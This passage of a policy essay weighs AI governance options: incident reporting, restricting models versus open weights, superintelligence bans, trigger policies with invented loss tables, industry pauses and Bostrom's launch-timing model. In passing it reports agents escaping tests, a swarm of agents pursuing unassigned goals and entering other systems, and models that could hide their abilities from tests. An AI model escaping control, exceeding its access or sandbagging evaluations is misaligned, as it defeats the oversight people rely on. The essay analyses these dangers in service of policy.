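Stronger measures depend on these policies, which is the best reply to the charge that they are weak. A government cannot order the shutdown of a dangerous system it does not know exists, and it will struggle to defend the order in court without independent evidence. But the reply works only if somebody acts on the information. If officials received ten reports of agents escaping their tests and did nothing, the public might wrongly believe that the problem was under control.

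People who see AI as an ordinary technology may object to the cost instead. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard because differing state rules are expensive to follow, especially for smaller firms. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate is a poor guide to what the rules cost because it depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

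The argument about small firms also has little force against the frontier laws, which apply only to frontier developers and impose their most expensive duties only on those with more than $500 million in revenue. New York will also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own if one is created that is at least as strict. The cost objection is stronger against SB 947, which covers far more than AI companies. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that the business group CalChamber complained that the bill's definitions were too broad or too vague for employers to follow. An employer who cannot tell whether a spreadsheet counts as an automated decision system has a fair complaint, which lawmakers could answer with a clearer definition.

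Some people who oppose blocking state AI laws still want some national rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and give catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He opposes a proposed three-year block on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. That would give companies the single standard they ask for, but it would probably be stricter than they want.

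*Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, answers the cost objection more sweepingly by arguing that if a change as large as the industrial revolution may come within years or decades, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of its going well is worth the cost. This will not persuade someone who doubts the premise, and it could justify almost any rule that might help. Governments also have limited staff and public patience, so a useless rule can crowd out a better one. A measure has a much stronger claim to support from both sides if it would be worth its cost even at a low ceiling. Incident reporting could meet that standard if it covered ordinary fraud and discrimination, but a requirement to report only billion-dollar disasters would offer very little to someone with Ruth's beliefs.

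## What should policy do where the two views call for opposite measures?

Audits and incident reports are useful whether the limits of AI capability are low or high. Other measures help under one assumption and cause harm under the other. Governments and companies have to decide whether to restrict powerful models or spread them, whether developers may publish models for anyone to run, and whether to stop pursuing superintelligence.

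### Restrict powerful models or spread them?

Suppose a company builds a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The model could help a hospital repair its systems, but it could also help a criminal break into them. The company could let only a few trusted organisations use the model, or sell it to everyone.

People who favour restriction argue that an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders must repair every one, often on old machines that nobody maintains. Biological weapons are harder still to defend against, because someone could release a virus in a day, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Restriction is also easier to reverse than an epidemic, because a company that has been too cautious can still sell the model the next year.

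Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach *nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear arms control, and argue against it in *AI as Normal Technology*. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, but knowledge of how to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling. If restrictions fail, a society that relied on them will have few other defences. Restriction also leaves a few companies in charge of technology that everyone depends on, so one theft or faulty update could do damage everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, partly by giving many defenders good tools.

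The case for restricting access to a model depends largely on what defenders could do in the meantime. If software companies get a new model three months before everyone else, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own products, which makes wider access less harmful. Three months would achieve little against a new pathogen unless somebody used them to stockpile masks and vaccines. So even someone who generally favours resilience has reason to restrict help with biological weapons for longer than help with finding software flaws.

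### Should developers publish the weights?

The two views conflict most over *open weights*. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see how people use the model or withdraw it.

Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely than any other form of access. A hospital can use the model without sending its patients' records to another company, researchers can study it without the developer's permission, and a small country doesn't have to fear that a foreign company will cut it off. The programmer Simon Willison describes an open letter of July 2026 that defended open weights by appealing to a long tradition of learning from existing technologies and improving them. Anthropic did not sign it, and three days later published its own position. In it, its chief executive,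 Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but added that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Publishing the weights of a model that is no more dangerous than those already public adds little risk. Models with new abilities are harder cases. If a government discovered a dangerous ability after publication, it could punish the developer but could not recall the copies, so any safety rule for open weights has to apply before release. Developers could, for example, wait until people had used equally capable closed models for some months without serious harm. If AI's capabilities turn out to be tightly limited, this test would only delay publication briefly. If they don't, some later model would fail the test, and its developer should never publish it.

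### Ban superintelligence or carry on?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio were among its signatories. Yudkowsky and Soares want a broader ban, which, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

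The case for a ban is that developers should have to prove a potentially lethal technology is safe, as drug companies do. A government can lift a ban that turns out to be unnecessary, but a launch that goes wrong might leave nobody to correct it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to what governments would have to do to enforce drastic measures, and their objection applies even to a ban on superintelligence alone, which sceptics don't expect anyone to build. Officials would need to track chips, license developers and monitor what researchers do with their computers. A few approved companies would control advanced AI, and the officials would control those companies. The law would also have to define superintelligence, a concept Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent, so officials would have a great deal of discretion. If AI is a normal technology, drastic measures would create the concentration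 of power that Narayanan and Kapoor most want to avoid, without making anyone safer.

This is a serious objection, but a race has the same problem if the ceiling on AI capability is high. A company or government that built a controllable superintelligence first could have far more power than any licensing agency.

Bostrom takes superintelligence seriously and still lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Developers might move their work to less careful countries or continue in secret. An exemption for national security could push research into the armed forces, where the public would know less about it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so capability would jump when it ended. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

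### An invented example

A third option is a *trigger policy*, a rule agreed in advance that imposes stricter measures once someone observes a specified capability or event. For example, a government could let companies sell their models freely, but test each one and restrict any that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

The numbers below are invented. They show how much worse each policy turns out than the best policy for that ceiling.

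| Policy | Loss if the ceiling is low | Loss if the ceiling is high |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 40 | 0 |
| Spread | 0 | 100 |
| Trigger | 5 | 25 |

Restriction deprives people of useful tools and gives a few companies too much power if the ceiling is low, while spreading the models leads to disaster if it is high. The trigger policy always causes some loss because of the testing, and the loss is larger if the ceiling is high because some damage occurs before the restrictions take hold. Its worst loss is 25, compared with 40 for restricting and 100 for spreading, so a government that knew nothing about the ceiling and wanted to keep its worst possible loss as small as possible would choose the trigger policy.

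A government with some idea of the odds can compare expected losses. If *p* is the chance of a high ceiling, the expected loss is 40(1 − *p*) from restricting, 100*p* from spreading, and 5 + 20*p* from the trigger policy. The trigger policy has the smallest expected loss when *p* is between about 6% and 58%.

This assumes that the trigger works. If it fires too late to prevent the disaster, the loss under a high ceiling is 100 instead of 25. A trigger that is certain to be late is never better than spreading, because the government pays for the tests and gets no protection. The last column shows how likely a late trigger can be before another policy becomes better.

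| Chance of a high ceiling | Restrict | Spread | Trigger that works | Highest acceptable chance that it fires late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Ruth) | 39.6 | 1 | 5.2 | None: spreading is better |
| 10% | 36 | 10 | 7 | 40% |
| 25% | 30 | 25 | 10 | 80% |
| 40% (Omar) | 24 | 40 | 13 | 37% |
| 70% | 12 | 70 | 19 | None: restricting is better |

Ruth would spread the models. Omar would choose the trigger policy if he thought the trigger had at least a 63% chance of firing in time, and would otherwise restrict the models. An unreliable trigger is most useful to people who are very unsure about the limits of AI capability, because they would expect large losses from either spreading or restricting the models.

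The example favors restriction by assuming that it prevents the disaster completely. If rivals or thieves undermined restriction often enough to cause an average loss of 50 under a high ceiling, a working trigger would be better than restriction at any value of *p*.

### Waiting for evidence

Triggers are meant to solve a problem that the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs for a group of governments, calls an *evidence dilemma*. AI can gain new abilities faster than scientists can find out how dangerous they are. If governments act on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may come from a disaster, or too late for anyone to prepare.

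The two sides can partly resolve this conflict by agreeing now on what evidence would trigger which measures. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed that developers commit to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. Someone who doubts that AI will ever have the ability can readily accept such a commitment, since they expect never to have to act on it.

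Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe how several companies could do this together. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. They resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor, or law.

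Triggers don't remove the dilemma entirely, because someone still has to choose the threshold before knowing which abilities matter, and the warning has to come before the damage. A model that could hide its abilities during tests would defeat the rule. Oversight is getting harder anyway, according to Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes her on recent models: "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

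### Have triggers worked so far?

Anthropic made one of the best-known promises of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes some sense, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But competition is also likely to be strongest when models are most capable, so a promise with this exception could lapse just when people need it.

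OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause training. In August OpenAI said it had halted one kind of training for two weeks. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", as it says in *People must remain in control of the future*. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests.

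These decisions show that a leading company can stop, which many people had doubted. They provide less evidence about triggers, because the training pauses came after agents had already entered other people's systems, and OpenAI decided for itself when to start again. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because a test revealed the fault before the public could use the model. None of these cases shows whether a company would stop for a year, or whether it would stop if its closest rival did not.

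Anthropic then delayed a model without waiting for an accident. It moved the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027 because it wanted better alignment and security first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The delay resembles a trigger, but smaller research projects continue, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

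### The argument over pace

The delay was part of a wider dispute about how fast AI should advance. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

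In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing goals nobody had given them. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

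Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. This is a good answer to people who ask why developers should slow down now after years of false alarms. It also gives developers a reason to keep building more capable models up to a point, which worries critics who think dangerous models may be close.

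President Trump rejected the proposal within two days. He told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes his view that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

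Trump's argument is most convincing to someone who assumes that AI could far exceed people and is confident that people can control whatever they build. If AI is a normal technology, a lead of a few months in the laboratory matters much less than how well a country uses AI afterwards. Winning the race also gains a country nothing if AI can far exceed people and nobody can control it. Trump could still be right that it would be a mistake for one country to slow down alone, which is why the employees asked for an international effort.

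Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, raised a different objection, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies can make such decisions themselves. But Anthropic removed its pledge to pause because of competition, and a system that depends on each company's judgement is only as safe as the least careful company.

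The voluntary White House accord, which Trump signed with the heads of six companies at the end of September, has so far led to measures on internal controls and audits rather than speed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under deadlines set in early December, the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

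Meanwhile, METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a co-founder admitting that the company had redacted much of the report, which makes METR's work harder to check. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news article, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after calling for a slower pace.

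### Speed limits and thresholds

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. But he now wants a federal law. OpenAI issued its own proposal within hours.

| Proposal | What would slow AI down | Who would decide | Position in December 2026 |
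|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Developers could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors for 60–90 days | Law, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait | Anthropic is trying a 14-day version |
| Amodei's thresholds | Regulators could block training or use if capability rose without matching safety | A qualified agency | No values chosen |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each new level | Shared standards between companies | No first threshold named |

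The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement. It would set a minimum length for each cycle of improvement. Ord proved that such a minimum rules out a singularity, though growth could still be very fast.

A minimum wait of 14 days per model generation would not slow AI development much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations between AI taking over its own development and a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while waits of 60–90 days would add 12–18 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. Both totals are upper estimates, because developers could do other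 work on the next model while they waited.

A threshold has to be set on some measure, and OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity has stayed meaningful while other tests went out of date, but Pachocki, who proposed it, concedes that it doesn't track performance on the tasks people care about. Training a model to reason can also make it more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something much more dangerous.

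The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with many of Amodei's aims but doubts that the tests and audits will have any "teeth". He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. He also says the evaluators now inside the companies have less access than the companies promised. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If Amodei would, the obstacle is enforcement, and better monitoring of chips might overcome it. If not, he and the people who want a ban disagree about whether superintelligence is worth the risk.

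Congress may take up some of these proposals in 2027, after the Democrats won both houses in November. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes.

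### How long should a delay last?

In his paper, Bostrom tries to calculate the best time to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people already alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for someone with a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

He first compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. When *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

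(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Almost all of this startling result comes from the figure of 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Each year of waiting reduces the chance of disaster, but some people who would have benefited die in the meantime. The best delay depends on the death rate, the initial risk, and how fast safety research reduces that risk. The table uses Bostrom's basic assumptions that the yearly chance of death is 1 in 40 before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after it. The table's figures also assume that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

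| Initial risk | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

For example, if the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the first year of waiting cuts it by ten percentage points, while 2.5% of people lose their chance to benefit, so waiting is clearly worth it. After 2.6 years the risk is down to about 3.4%, and waiting longer would do more harm than good. Waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile when safety research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed when research is very fast.

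These delays are too short because the model assumes too high a death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. The model spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining lives, but most people die old, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the model implies. With the real death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years.

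People would also disagree about the best date because their prospects differ. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not survive a delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. Giving weight to future generations could favour a later one, and he cites his earlier work showing that very long delays can be justified if they reduce existential risk. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left this perspective out and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, which he finds abhorrent.

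Bostrom makes a more useful suggestion about when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing about it. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before using it widely. Amodei's remark about bacteria is based on the same idea. The plan is dangerous if a system can do serious harm while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale in July 2026.

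In his last version of the model, nobody knows the true risk, and researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is then a kind of trigger policy with no fixed launch date, in which developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines can identify an obviously terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% chance of killing everyone from a 20% chance.
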